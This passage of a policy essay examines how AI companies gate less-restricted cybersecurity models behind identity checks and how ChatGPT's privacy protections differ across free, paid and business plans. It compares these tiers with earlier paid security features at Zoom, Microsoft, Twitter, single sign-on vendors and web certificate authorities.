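An individual approved for Blue therefore gets fewer refusals on older models but not on the newest ones. Anthropic lets individuals with Defense Access use its newest Mythos model. Axios contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's in April, but by December Anthropic was arguably offering more to independent defenders.

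OpenAI states that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval for Daybreak. But an individual needs an eligible paid plan to apply, so Free users are excluded before OpenAI considers their skills or intentions.

### Who should pass an identity check?

The main argument for checking identities is that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A hospital's security tester may need working attack code to prove that a flaw is serious, and a thief may want the same code to steal patient records. The provider can't confirm from the prompt that the tester has the hospital's permission, but her identity, employer and past work give it evidence that a safety classifier doesn't have.

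Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned user can quickly create a new email address but can't easily get another passport. OpenAI also requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

Providers could avoid much of this by refusing all advanced security requests, but defenders would lose useful tools and some attackers would find others. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment but argues that helping defenders is worth those risks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

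The objection is that the checks favour large, established organisations. Suppose a tester leaves a bank to start a one-person firm. For its Red Team level, Anthropic would accept as proof either a recent public credit to the firm for finding a catalogued software flaw or a recognised accreditation. Without either, the new firm would fail however good the tester was, because it would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Even with the right proof, a firm must have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

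Independent researchers can't apply for that level. Some of them maintain free software that large companies depend on, so the wider public is also harmed if these maintainers have weaker tools than the people attacking their code. Identity checks also reduce privacy, since Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so some researchers can't join no matter what documents they have.

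Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites non-profit organisations, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to request subsidised use, but doesn't promise to fund them. Such funding helps people who can't afford access, but not those who fail the eligibility rules.

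Anthropic can approve a security firm to use its vetted models for clients, provided that the firm's staff review the results and the clients never prompt the models themselves. A small clinic could then get a better security test without applying to Anthropic, but it would have to pay the firm.

The objection is stronger for offensive research, where a skilled person without an organisation can't apply to either company, than for defensive work, where both companies accept individuals and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The stricter rule has a safety reason, because attack code can do more damage than a malware report and an organisation can supervise the person writing it. But a solo researcher with a long public record may be safer than the least experienced of 75 users at an approved firm.

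Individuals also have little recourse when a check goes wrong. OpenAI removed some people's Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

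## Who ends up with the weaker protections?

Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT has a consumer account, including most people who pay for it. Only a small minority get the stronger default protections, usually because an employer or school has signed a contract. Everyone else can protect their privacy more by spending a few minutes in the settings menu than by buying a subscription, but studies suggest that many people don't know that the settings exist or what they do.

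### How many people pay

In early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so roughly 1 in 12 users paid. The subscriber count includes business subscriptions, but OpenAI hasn't said how many.

OpenAI last gave separate figures for individual and business customers in February, when it had over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, out of more than 900 million weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About 85% of paying users were individuals, whose chats OpenAI trains on unless they opt out. Only about 1% of weekly users had a paid business account, which is excluded from training by default. These shares are rough because some subscribers don't use ChatGPT every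 week, but even a large error would leave the great majority of users on consumer terms.

### Who the users are

OpenAI's own researchers have published the largest studies of ChatGPT use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI now updates this work regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) also covers the Go plan and runs from July 2024 to September 2026.

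In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examines data from a million messages a month. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of the messages in September 2026, down from 39.3% in July 2024. People aged 65 and over sent 2.7%. About 32% of messages concerned work, down from 52%.

When ChatGPT had about 900 million users, almost 90% of them lived outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that user numbers have grown fastest in Africa, Asia and less developed countries since July 2023. This growth is relative to each region's starting point, and some of those regions started with few users.

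Much less is known about income. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, but this doesn't show who pays for it. OpenAI's charts of age and country don't show this either, because they combine Free users with subscribers. Richer people probably subscribe more often, but these figures don't prove it.

Both OpenAI studies leave out business accounts, under-18s and anyone who has opted out of training. Chatterji and colleagues also left out signed-out users and deleted conversations. A child who uses ChatGPT without an account has some of the weakest safeguards and doesn't appear in their data. Deleted chats about sensitive subjects such as divorce are missing too, so their study probably understates sensitive use.

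### What people tell a chatbot

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is a study by researchers outside OpenAI of what people disclose to ChatGPT. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to upload their full chat histories. A language model detected personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Of the messages with personal information, a quarter concerned jobs or education, 12% concerned the user's mood, personality or state of mind, and 4% concerned physical health. Nearly 2%, or about 8,000 messages, contained account credentials.

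People willing to give strangers their whole chat history for money may care less about privacy than most, so other users might disclose less in their chats. But the donors could have removed their most embarrassing conversations before sending the rest.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in the same four countries. Using a broad definition, the researchers found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. The largest category was people giving their age, sex or occupation as background to a health or fitness question, followed by diet, exercise and sleep. The researchers rated 3.6% of all conversations as high or extreme privacy risks, for example because they named a hospital or doctor. That is an average of about six conversations per person, although heavy users probably account for many of them.

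An older study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), reported a much higher rate of disclosure. It found names or other identifiers in over 70% of the queries checked, and sensitive topics such as drug use or sexual preferences in almost 15%. The software counted the names of organisations and fictional characters, so 70% greatly overstates how often people revealed something private about themselves. The users had also agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access, and some may have come for tasks that ordinary chatbots refuse.

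| Study | What it sampled | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million messages on Free, Plus and Pro, May 2024 to June 2025 | Commercial tiers, under-18s, signed-out users, people who opted out of training, deleted chats |
| OpenAI's Signals data, described by Rijo | 1 million messages a month on Free, Go, Plus and Pro, July 2024 to September 2026 | Commercial tiers, Codex, under-18s, people who opted out of training, deleted accounts |
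| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages from paid donors in four countries, up to February 2026 | People unwilling to donate; the donors' plans |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations from the same group of donors | The same, and people with 10 or fewer messages |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 English conversations with GPT models | People using their own ChatGPT accounts |

The donors reported their age, gender and country but not their ChatGPT plan, so the two studies can't show whether free users reveal more than subscribers do.

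A study by Zaman and Garimella offers some evidence on how well de-identification works, which matters because OpenAI can keep de-identified training copies of consumer chats after users delete the originals. They removed messages in which donors stated things such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess the donors' traits from the rest. The model guessed the right country for about 81% of donors, compared with 43% if it had always guessed India. It did less well on gender, guessing correctly for about 76%, compared with 66% if it had always guessed male. It didn't place any donor aged 45 or over in the right age group.

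Knowing that someone is a Brazilian woman narrows the possibilities for a reader who also knows her job and diagnosis, though it doesn't identify her by itself.

### What people know, and how many opt out

In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They also refused to trade their emails, search histories or device access for premium features, even when the offer was worth $200.

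*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes ten people working through tasks with a chatbot. Eight showed no sign of thinking about how to protect sensitive information, and they pasted in most of what they had. When the researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details, all ten became aware of them, and participants began to anonymise what it flagged. They made little effort to protect details the panel missed. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a timely warning helps more than a general concern about privacy.

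Many users also have only a vague idea of what happens to their chats. When participants in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024) were asked about the risks, only 11 (27%) mentioned that chatbots store and use data. Six named a specific consequence, such as blackmail, tracking or unwanted advertising.

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) asked its interviewees more directly about settings. Only five knew about ChatGPT's existing privacy controls, including its training opt-out. At the time, users who wanted to opt out and keep their chat history had to fill in a form linked from a help article. They can now do both with one switch, so more people may know about the opt-out today.

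No major provider appears to publish how many of its users opt out of training. OpenAI could easily calculate the figure, because it has to identify those users to exclude them from its studies. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell whether the opt-out protects 10% of ChatGPT's users or 0.1%.

### People who ask about their health or feelings

Someone who can't get a medical appointment may ask a chatbot instead. Zaman and Hoque describe free and cheap assistants as informal "digital doctors" in countries with too few physicians and high medical bills. Brazilian donors had the highest share of conversations rated as high or extreme privacy risks, at 5.5%, compared with 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries. The researchers suggest that long waits for public healthcare explain the difference, but they didn't test this, and it might instead reflect differences in the kinds of people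 who donated in each country.

Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. People on consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day.

ChatGPT may also remember what these users say. Zaman and Hoque studied 7,051 ChatGPT memories from 766 donors. They classified 41% as containing health information, mostly background details. ChatGPT had saved over 95% of all the memories without being asked, judging by whether the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember this". One memory, which the researchers altered to hide the person's identity, recorded treatment for opioid addiction. On Free and Go, OpenAI may also use memories to choose ads, depending on the user's region and settings.

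A patient who upgrades from Free to Plus avoids the ads and gets a model that makes somewhat fewer mistakes, but OpenAI's rules on training, storage and human review stay the same. To get commercial terms, she would need a hospital or clinic that has bought them. A patient with a doctor may therefore have her letter summarised under a health-data agreement, while one who can't find a doctor types the same symptoms into a consumer account.

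Free ChatGPT users can turn off training on their chats or use a temporary chat, but they have to learn about these protections and switch them on themselves. Doctors' offices, by contrast, have to protect patients' records even if the patients don't know the rules.

### Workers who use their own accounts

People also do a lot of work through consumer accounts, outside their employers' contracts. Using OpenAI's figures, Chatterji and colleagues estimated that consumer users sent about 716 million work-related messages a day in June 2025, up from 213 million a year earlier. Work's share of messages fell over that year because personal use grew even faster.

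Writing made up 40% of the work messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. If the same proportion applies at work, people were giving ChatGPT existing text for work about 190 million times a day:

716 million × 0.40 × 2/3 ≈ 191 million

Much of this text would be harmless, such as a draft invitation to an office party, and some users are self-employed and have no employer's account. But Mireshghallah and colleagues found private business emails that people had pasted in word for word, including one that gave the agreed figure in a negotiation. They detected personal identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

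OpenAI took its sample only from people who hadn't opted out of training, so every work message it classified came from an account whose conversations the company could train on.

People whose information a worker enters are also at risk. Suppose an accountant pastes a client's tax return into her ChatGPT Plus account. The client didn't choose that plan and probably doesn't know that OpenAI has the document. Even if the accountant has turned training off, she may have broken her duty of confidentiality.

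An employer can reduce the problem by buying accounts for its staff, though some will still prefer a personal account that their manager can't read.

For most firms, price is a weak reason to avoid the Business plan. In the United States, two Business seats billed yearly cost the same as two Plus subscriptions, so a firm that already pays for its employees' Plus accounts could often get better data terms without paying more.

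### Cheap subscriptions in poorer countries

OpenAI presents Free and Go as low-cost access for people in less developed countries. In India, Go costs around $5 a month, according to The Decoder, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering new subscribers there a free year. These offers reach many young people. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) shows that people aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of the country's messages, compared with about a third worldwide.

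Go has the same ads and training default as Free, so a free year of Go doesn't move an Indian student to a less private plan. Those terms also stay the same whether she pays for Go or returns to Free when the year ends, though by then she may rely on Go's larger allowance.

Stronger privacy costs a larger share of a low income. At the American price of $20 a month, Plus would use up nearly 7% of the income of someone who earns $300 a month, but only 0.4% for someone who earns $5,000. Local prices may differ, but a discount on Go doesn't help someone who wants Plus to avoid ads.

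Advertisers also pay much less to reach people in these countries. Pinterest, for example, makes $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, The Decoder reports. If the same is true of ChatGPT, ads will pay for few of the answers it gives Indian users. OpenAI would then have more reason to value other things those users provide, such as conversations in languages that are scarce online. This incentive is speculative, and OpenAI's published training default is the same in India as in the United States.

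Users in poorer countries don't always get worse terms. In its older Copilot app, for example, Microsoft exempts users in Nigeria and Brazil from training, but not Americans.

### Is privacy becoming a luxury?

People who pay more for ChatGPT get more of some privacy protections but not of others.

| What an American user wants | Cheapest way to get it | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No training on new chats | Turn off the setting on any plan | $0 |
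| No training unless she agrees first | Two Business seats, billed yearly, or the API | $40 for two people, or by usage |
| No ads, with fewer messages and tools | The Ads-Free option | $0 |
| No ads, with the full set of tools | Plus | $20 |
| No storage after the model answers | Zero data retention | Not sold to individuals as a ChatGPT plan |

Ads fit the luxury argument best. A Free user who wants to avoid them without losing features has to pay, and $240 a year is a lot of money for many people. Zero data retention fits the argument less well, because even a rich person can't simply add it to her ChatGPT account.

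The training default does not fit this pattern well, because it is the same on Free and on the most expensive consumer plan. A freelancer working alone is in a more awkward position, since Business requires at least two seats. She can use the API, which has the same training default as Business and charges only for usage, but that takes some technical skill or a third-party app whose privacy policy she would also have to trust.

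To keep their data out of model training, users mostly need knowledge and attention, which may well be unequally distributed too. A lawyer whose firm runs a course on AI and confidentiality is more likely to find the opt-out setting than a teenager who has just left school. Free controls would then still protect better-off people more. The existing studies of awareness are too small to show whether this happens.

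Free access is also worth a great deal to the people who use it. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, the value they got beyond what they paid. A free assistant with ads may be far better for a poor student than a more private one she can't afford. If strict data rules made OpenAI close the Free tier, the rules would probably hurt many of the people they were meant to protect.

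OpenAI already lets people opt out of training and keep using the Free tier, so it evidently doesn't need every user's conversations to offer the service. The value of free access is therefore a better justification for ads than for training on conversations by default. OpenAI argued in its announcement of the usage study that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", and people don't usually expect a basic right to come with weaker privacy for those who can't pay.

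### Weaker protection and actual harm

The differences in the rules are easy to document, and in a few cases they have affected whose chats other people could see. OpenAI's contractors and the New York Times's lawyers both got access to consumers' chats, but generally not to those of users on commercial terms.

It is much harder to show that anyone suffered further harm as a result. The disclosure studies measure what people typed, and none followed the donors to find out whether they lost a job, paid a blackmailer or got worse treatment from an insurer. The lawyers had to keep the chats confidential, and there is no public evidence that a contractor has used one against its author.

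This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. If someone's employer learned about her depression, she might never find out that the information came from a chatbot. Harm to a third party, such as the accountant's client, would be even harder to trace. People also differ in how much an exposure could hurt them. A stranger can do little with the news of a broken ankle, but a gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality could face prison if someone connected a conversation to him.

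Researchers could reduce this uncertainty fairly easily by asking participants in the next data-donation study which plan they have and whether they have turned training off, then comparing what each group discloses. OpenAI could also publish opt-out rates by plan, country and age without revealing anything about individuals. If Free users in Nigeria opted out about as often as Pro subscribers in California, the training default would look like a problem that most consumers share. If they opted out a tenth as often, there would be a much stronger case that the current system leaves poorer users with less privacy.

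## What happened when earlier software charged for protection?

Software companies charged extra for protection long before ChatGPT. Zoom planned to sell stronger encryption, Microsoft sold security logs, and most websites had to buy certificates to encrypt their traffic. All three later became free for most of the people or organisations that had gone without them. Twitter instead began charging for a protection that had been free, and many business software companies still charge extra for single sign-on.

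### Zoom's encrypted meetings

In May 2020, when Zoom had over 300 million daily meeting participants, it announced that it would build end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices hold the keys that unscramble a meeting. Zoom already encrypted its meetings, but its own servers generated the keys, so the company could in principle access the meetings.

In *Zoom Acquires Keybase* (2020), Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, originally promised the encryption feature to "all paid accounts". A few weeks later, he explained that he didn't want to give it to free users because Zoom wanted to work with the FBI and local police when people used the service "for a bad purpose", according to *Zoom's Additional Encryption Measures Will Only Protect Paying Users* (2020) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group.

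Zoom had a real problem to solve by charging for protection. Anyone could open a free account with a made-up name, use it to abuse people, and open another when Zoom banned the first. Paying customers usually leave a card number and a billing address, so payment served as a rough identity check.

But Yuan's promises made it unclear how much the police would gain. In the May announcement, he wrote that Zoom didn't monitor what people said in meetings, and would never build a way to decrypt live meetings for the authorities or let its staff join secretly. Zoom looked for abusive users by running automated checks on other data, which it could still do if it couldn't read the meetings. BGR reported that Yuan also said Zoom didn't share information with law enforcement "except in circumstances like child sex abuse". The plan would therefore have denied encryption to every free user because of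 what were probably very few cases, though some would have been extremely serious.

On 17 June, six weeks after the first announcement, Zoom gave way. Yuan's *End-to-End Encryption Update* (2020) extended the feature to free users who completed a one-time check, such as confirming a phone number by text message. The check takes an honest user about a minute but makes it much harder to create hundreds of abusive accounts. However, a free user has to give Zoom her phone number to get more privacy, which could deter a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner.

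Yuan credited the change to new technology and to talks with civil liberties groups, child safety advocates and government representatives. Grant (2020), in *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure*, credited pressure from members of Congress and the public. Both probably mattered, because criticism gave Zoom a reason to reconsider and phone verification let it change course while still addressing its concern about abuse.

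Zoom made the feature available to everyone but left it off by default. A host has to switch it on for each meeting, and people then can't dial in from an ordinary phone. Many free users have presumably never used it, just as many ChatGPT users have presumably never opened the training setting.

An AI company can't copy Zoom's encryption directly, because a model can't answer an encrypted prompt. The argument about anonymous accounts applies better. OpenAI and Anthropic both require individuals who apply for their security research programmes to have a paid plan or an API account, and then also check their identities. If the identity check provides most of the protection, as it did at Zoom, the payment requirement adds little safety.

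### Microsoft's paid security logs

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first because it had paid for a better licence, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a group of US officials and private experts who investigated major cyberattacks. State's premium licence, called G5, included a log that recorded each time a person or program opened an email. The department's security team had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for unusual programs reading people's mail.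 The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. It had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and told Microsoft the same day.

Other victims had much less evidence. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the hackers had taken data two days earlier. Later logs showed that they had first got in on 6 June, 17 days before Commerce heard about it. Microsoft then turned on the premium logs for Commerce, but these recorded only new activity. It had no older records to hand over because it didn't collect them for customers without the licence. British investigators had the same problem, since none of the victims in Britain had the premium logs.

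Free logs would probably have helped most victims more with finding out afterwards which emails the hackers had read than with spotting the break-in. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department, by contrast, had spent three years learning what suspicious access to its mailboxes looked like. The Board did not conclude that every victim would have caught the hackers if the logs had been free.

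The board blamed the intrusion itself on Microsoft's security failures, not on its prices. The hackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for its consumer email system to forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had automated the replacement of old keys in its enterprise system, but not yet in its consumer system. Because of a second flaw, the consumer key also worked on enterprise accounts. A weakness in the consumer service therefore exposed some of Microsoft's most important government customers. The same could happen to an AI company that runs its consumer and enterprise products on shared systems but maintains the consumer side less carefully.

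Microsoft widened its free logging on 19 July, about a week after disclosing the attack. According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, customers on the standard service would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log. Microsoft would also keep their logs for 180 days by default, up from 90. It reserved some features for premium customers, including longer storage and tools for moving logs into other software.

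The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been pressing for the change well before the attack. Its director said at the time that the agency had worked with Microsoft on the issue for over a year. Intelligence Community News' *CISA and Microsoft expand logging access* adds that CISA's staff had spent several years identifying important logs that cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. The attack probably led to a quick decision after slow negotiations. The rollout took longer, and in early 2024 CISA was still announcing the arrival of the new logs at federal agencies, along with a guide to using them.

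The board wanted other cloud companies to follow. It wrote that charging for detailed security logs "should stop", and recommended that companies keep records of all access to customers' business data, including their own access, for at least six months at no extra charge.

Even six months can be too short. In September 2023, Microsoft thought the hackers might have obtained the key as early as April 2021, but hardly anyone could check the whole period. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023, and those on the more expensive E5 licence only to September 2022.

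An AI user might want a similar record of logins to her account, as well as the log of staff access that Christakis proposes. Neither record needs to contain the chats, so both could improve security without creating another archive of private conversations.

### Twitter's text-message codes

In February 2023, Twitter, now called X, announced that only subscribers to Twitter Blue could receive login codes by text message, a protection that had been free. These codes are a form of two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

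Twitter's stated reason was that criminals had abused codes sent to phone numbers. X's *Account Security* describes these codes as generally the least secure kind of two-factor login, because a criminal can take over someone's phone number or trick them into typing the code into a fake page. But this doesn't explain why Twitter would still sell this method to subscribers. Cost is a better explanation, since Twitter had to pay for each message. Its owner, Elon Musk, claimed that phone companies were cheating it out of $60 million a year by generating fake messages.

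Users who didn't subscribe could switch to a free authentication app, which generates codes on the phone, or to a physical security key. Both are safer than text messages, so a free user who switched was better protected than a subscriber who stayed with text-message codes. But Twitter planned to turn off those codes after 20 March for anyone who hadn't subscribed, so free users who ignored the notice could be left with only a password.

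The number at risk was a small share of Twitter's users. In late 2021, only 2.6% of active accounts had any kind of two-factor login, and nearly 75% of those used text messages, according to Packet Storm's *Twitter’s Two Factor Authentication Change Doesn’t Make Sense*. For every million active users:

1,000,000 × 0.026 × 0.75 = 19,500 people using text-message codes

If a third of them did nothing, 6,500 people per million would have lost their second layer of protection, a quarter of everyone who had one. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because X's published account security figures end in December 2021, more than a year before the change.

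Some people couldn't buy a subscription. WNYC's *Twitter will limit uses of SMS 2-factor authentication* reported that Twitter Blue was available in only 15 countries. The campaigner Evan Greer called the SMS restriction a gift to authoritarian governments, which might block an authentication app or make using one a crime. This objection is strongest for a dissident in a country where Twitter didn't sell subscriptions and the government had banned the apps, and much weaker for most users in the United States.

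Unlike Zoom, Twitter didn't reverse its policy after the criticism. Blue cost $11 a month on phones when Twitter introduced the restriction. The company later included text-message codes in a $3 tier, according to SlashGear's *Twitter Rolls Out Premium+ And Basic Subscription Tiers*. It isn't clear whether the restriction still applies. An undated guide from the password company Bitwarden lists the codes as available only to Premium subscribers, while X's *How to use two-factor authentication* describes the option without mentioning a subscription.

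Charging for this protection did less harm than it first appears because free users had a better alternative. It is also useful to ask whether free users of AI products have an alternative to a paid protection. A ChatGPT user who can't get an Enterprise account's storage rules can still use a temporary chat, but she can't do much when a protection has no free substitute.

### The "SSO tax"

Single sign-on (SSO), which gives employees one login for all their work software, is the clearest case of a protection that has stayed expensive. Many small firms go without it and keep passwords in a shared spreadsheet.

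CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) examined why, using focus groups and discussions with software sellers, small businesses and the firms that manage their technology. It found that sellers often include SSO only in a premium plan, which has a higher price per user and a minimum number of users. Customers call the extra cost the "SSO tax".

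The minimum can matter more than the price. Suppose a firm with 8 employees pays $10 a month for each of them. The cheapest plan with SSO costs $25 per user and requires at least 20 users:

Basic plan: 8 × $10 = $80 a month

Plan with SSO: 20 × $25 = $500 a month

The price per user is two and a half times as high, but the firm's bill is more than six times as high. These prices are invented, but the two-seat minimum on ChatGPT Business creates a mild version of the same problem.

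Sellers told CISA that the price was justified and that they offered different plans for different budgets. Charging extra for SSO has a reasonable economic rationale. Large companies usually need SSO and small ones often don't, so a seller can use it to charge large customers more while keeping the basic plan cheap. If every plan had to include SSO, the seller might raise the price of the basic plan, and some small firms would pay more for a feature they never used.

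CISA accepts that bundling is a normal pricing strategy but thinks sellers shouldn't use essential security to push customers into buying premium features. It recommends selling SSO separately from those features and setting more flexible minimums. Small firms could also pool their licences through the company that manages their technology. A seller could still charge large companies more for extras such as faster support or advanced reporting.

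Firms also faced obstacles besides price. In *Why SMBs Don't Deploy Single Sign On (SSO)*, CISA's blog post about the study, Livingston and Lord write that some firms didn't think SSO was worth the money. Others found it hard to set up, and even technically skilled customers had to ask for help repeatedly because the instructions were incomplete or wrong. Many firms thought seriously about the risk only after something had gone wrong. SSO can also add a risk, because an attacker who breaks into the login provider may reach many services. After a breach at Okta, a large login provider, some experts advised companies to keep their security tools outside SSO, but CISA reports that analysts still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

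Focus groups are good at uncovering reasons like these but can't show how many firms would adopt SSO if it were free. A software company could find out by giving a random half of its small customers free SSO and counting how many had it working six months later. If only 5% did, better instructions would probably do more good than a lower price.

Governments have argued for including SSO but have mostly not required it. In guidance published in October 2023, CISA and security agencies from a dozen other countries wrote that security shouldn't be "a luxury option" and that companies should include it as carmakers include seatbelts. The guidance, which appears on the Australian government's website as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design*, also covers AI systems and models. CISA's voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge* asks companies to work towards products that include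 SSO, logging and multi-factor login at no extra cost.

The seatbelt comparison doesn't quite fit a voluntary pledge, because American law has required seatbelts in new cars since 1968. Without a similar rule, each software company decides which plans include SSO. OpenAI included it in ChatGPT Business in 2025, but many other sellers still reserve it for their most expensive plans.

### Free certificates for websites

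A website needs a digital certificate before a browser can open an encrypted connection to it. The certificate helps the browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities used to sell most certificates, often for tens or hundreds of dollars a year. Website owners usually had to install each certificate by hand and remember to renew it. A few authorities gave away basic certificates, but many small sites had no certificate.

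A website owner who didn't buy a certificate saved money, but her visitors took much of the risk. If a page was unencrypted, someone running the wifi in a café could read what a customer typed or change what she saw. The customer had no say in whether the site bought a certificate, just as an accountant's client has no say in which ChatGPT plan the accountant uses.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose backers include Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued free certificates and automated the process. A program on the website's server proves that it controls the address, obtains the certificate and renews it.

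Encryption then spread quickly. Mozilla measures it as the share of pages that Firefox users load over an encrypted connection. That share was about 40% when Let's Encrypt opened, 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. By then Let's Encrypt was serving nearly 192 million websites on an annual budget of about $3.35 million:

$3.35 million ÷ 192 million ≈ $0.017, or less than 2 cents per website per year

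Certificates had cost so much more largely because of manual work, sales and profit, not because the encryption itself was expensive.

Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the increase. In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and the internet company Cloudflare began giving its customers free certificates. From July 2018, Google's Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave site owners a strong reason to encrypt. Most page loads also come from large sites, which could always afford a certificate.

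Researchers could estimate the effect of free certificates more directly by comparing small websites whose hosting companies turned the certificates on automatically with similar sites whose hosts did so a year later. Google's pressure applied to both groups, so the difference between them during that year would show how much free, automatic certificates achieved by themselves.

The abuse argument came up here too, because fraudsters could also get free certificates, and a fake bank site might show the same padlock as a real one. But this kind of certificate confirms only the site's address, not its owner's honesty. Refusing to issue free certificates would have denied encryption to millions of small sites and only inconvenienced fraudsters, who could buy a certificate for a few dollars.

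The biggest difference from AI is that an outsider could provide this protection. Browsers accept certificates from any authority that meets their standards, so a non-profit could compete with the companies that charged for them. A non-profit can't stop OpenAI from training on a ChatGPT conversation. The closest equivalent is a model with downloadable weights, which people can run on their own computers without sending their chats to anyone, but running a good one takes some technical skill and a powerful machine.

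### What made protections universal

| Case | What non-payers lacked | What happened | Most important causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2020 | End-to-end encryption | Free users got it after a phone check | Public and political pressure, and a cheap way to limit abuse |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Detailed security logs | Standard business and government customers got most of them | A major break-in, after a year of government pressure |
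| Twitter, 2023 | Text-message login codes | The company kept the restriction | Not reversed; each message cost money |
| Single sign-on | One secure login for all work software | Some sellers include it, many still charge | Government advice, without a requirement |
| Web certificates, from 2015 | Encrypted websites | Almost any site can get one free | Automation, charitable funding and pressure from browsers |

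Protections seem much more likely to become free when they cost little to provide. Zoom didn't have to pay for each encrypted meeting the way Twitter paid for each text message, and automation made certificates almost free to issue. But low cost isn't enough. Sellers still charge for SSO, even though it adds little to the cost of serving each extra customer, because it helps them identify the companies that will pay more.

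Public criticism isn't enough either, since Zoom and Twitter both faced it and only Zoom changed course. Zoom was trying to win the trust of schools and businesses that had recently started to depend on it, while Twitter was cutting costs and could point to a free alternative. Microsoft depended on government customers, who had a strong complaint and a lot of money to spend.

Turning off training on consumer chats would be more like offering SSO than like sending text messages, because leaving a conversation out of the training data costs an AI company very little. The company does give up data it values, though. Ad-free chats are closer to Twitter's text messages, because OpenAI loses revenue with each ad it doesn't show. If the older cases are a guide, criticism is unlikely to change either default unless it threatens business the company cares about.

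The table covers only five cases, and they aren't a fair sample, so it would be a mistake to infer that three in five paid protections eventually become free. Journalists write about a company that backs down after a public row or changes its prices after Chinese hackers read a cabinet secretary's email, but rarely about one that quietly keeps charging for the same feature for ten years.

Researchers could get a better estimate by using archived price pages to list every security feature that cost extra in 100 widely used products in 2016, then checking how many of those features the basic plans included ten years later. They could also see whether the features that became free were mostly cheap ones or ones that had been involved in a public incident.

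Some features on such a list would probably have stayed paid without hurting anyone much. Certificate authorities still sell extended validation certificates, for which they check the legal identity of the company behind a website. Browsers used to show the company's name prominently beside the address. Google's researchers found that people behaved much the same when the name disappeared, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in 2019. Most websites do without these certificates, and their visitors get the same encryption.

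## Does the law allow privacy to be sold as an upgrade?

In the European Union, a company may charge for an ad-free chatbot, but it can't charge people for using their data protection rights. A very large company usually can't make payment the only way to avoid tracking. American law restricts companies much less. California limits how companies can treat people who use certain privacy rights, and federal law mostly requires them to keep their promises. Courts have applied very few of these rules to chatbots.

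### Who answers for the data

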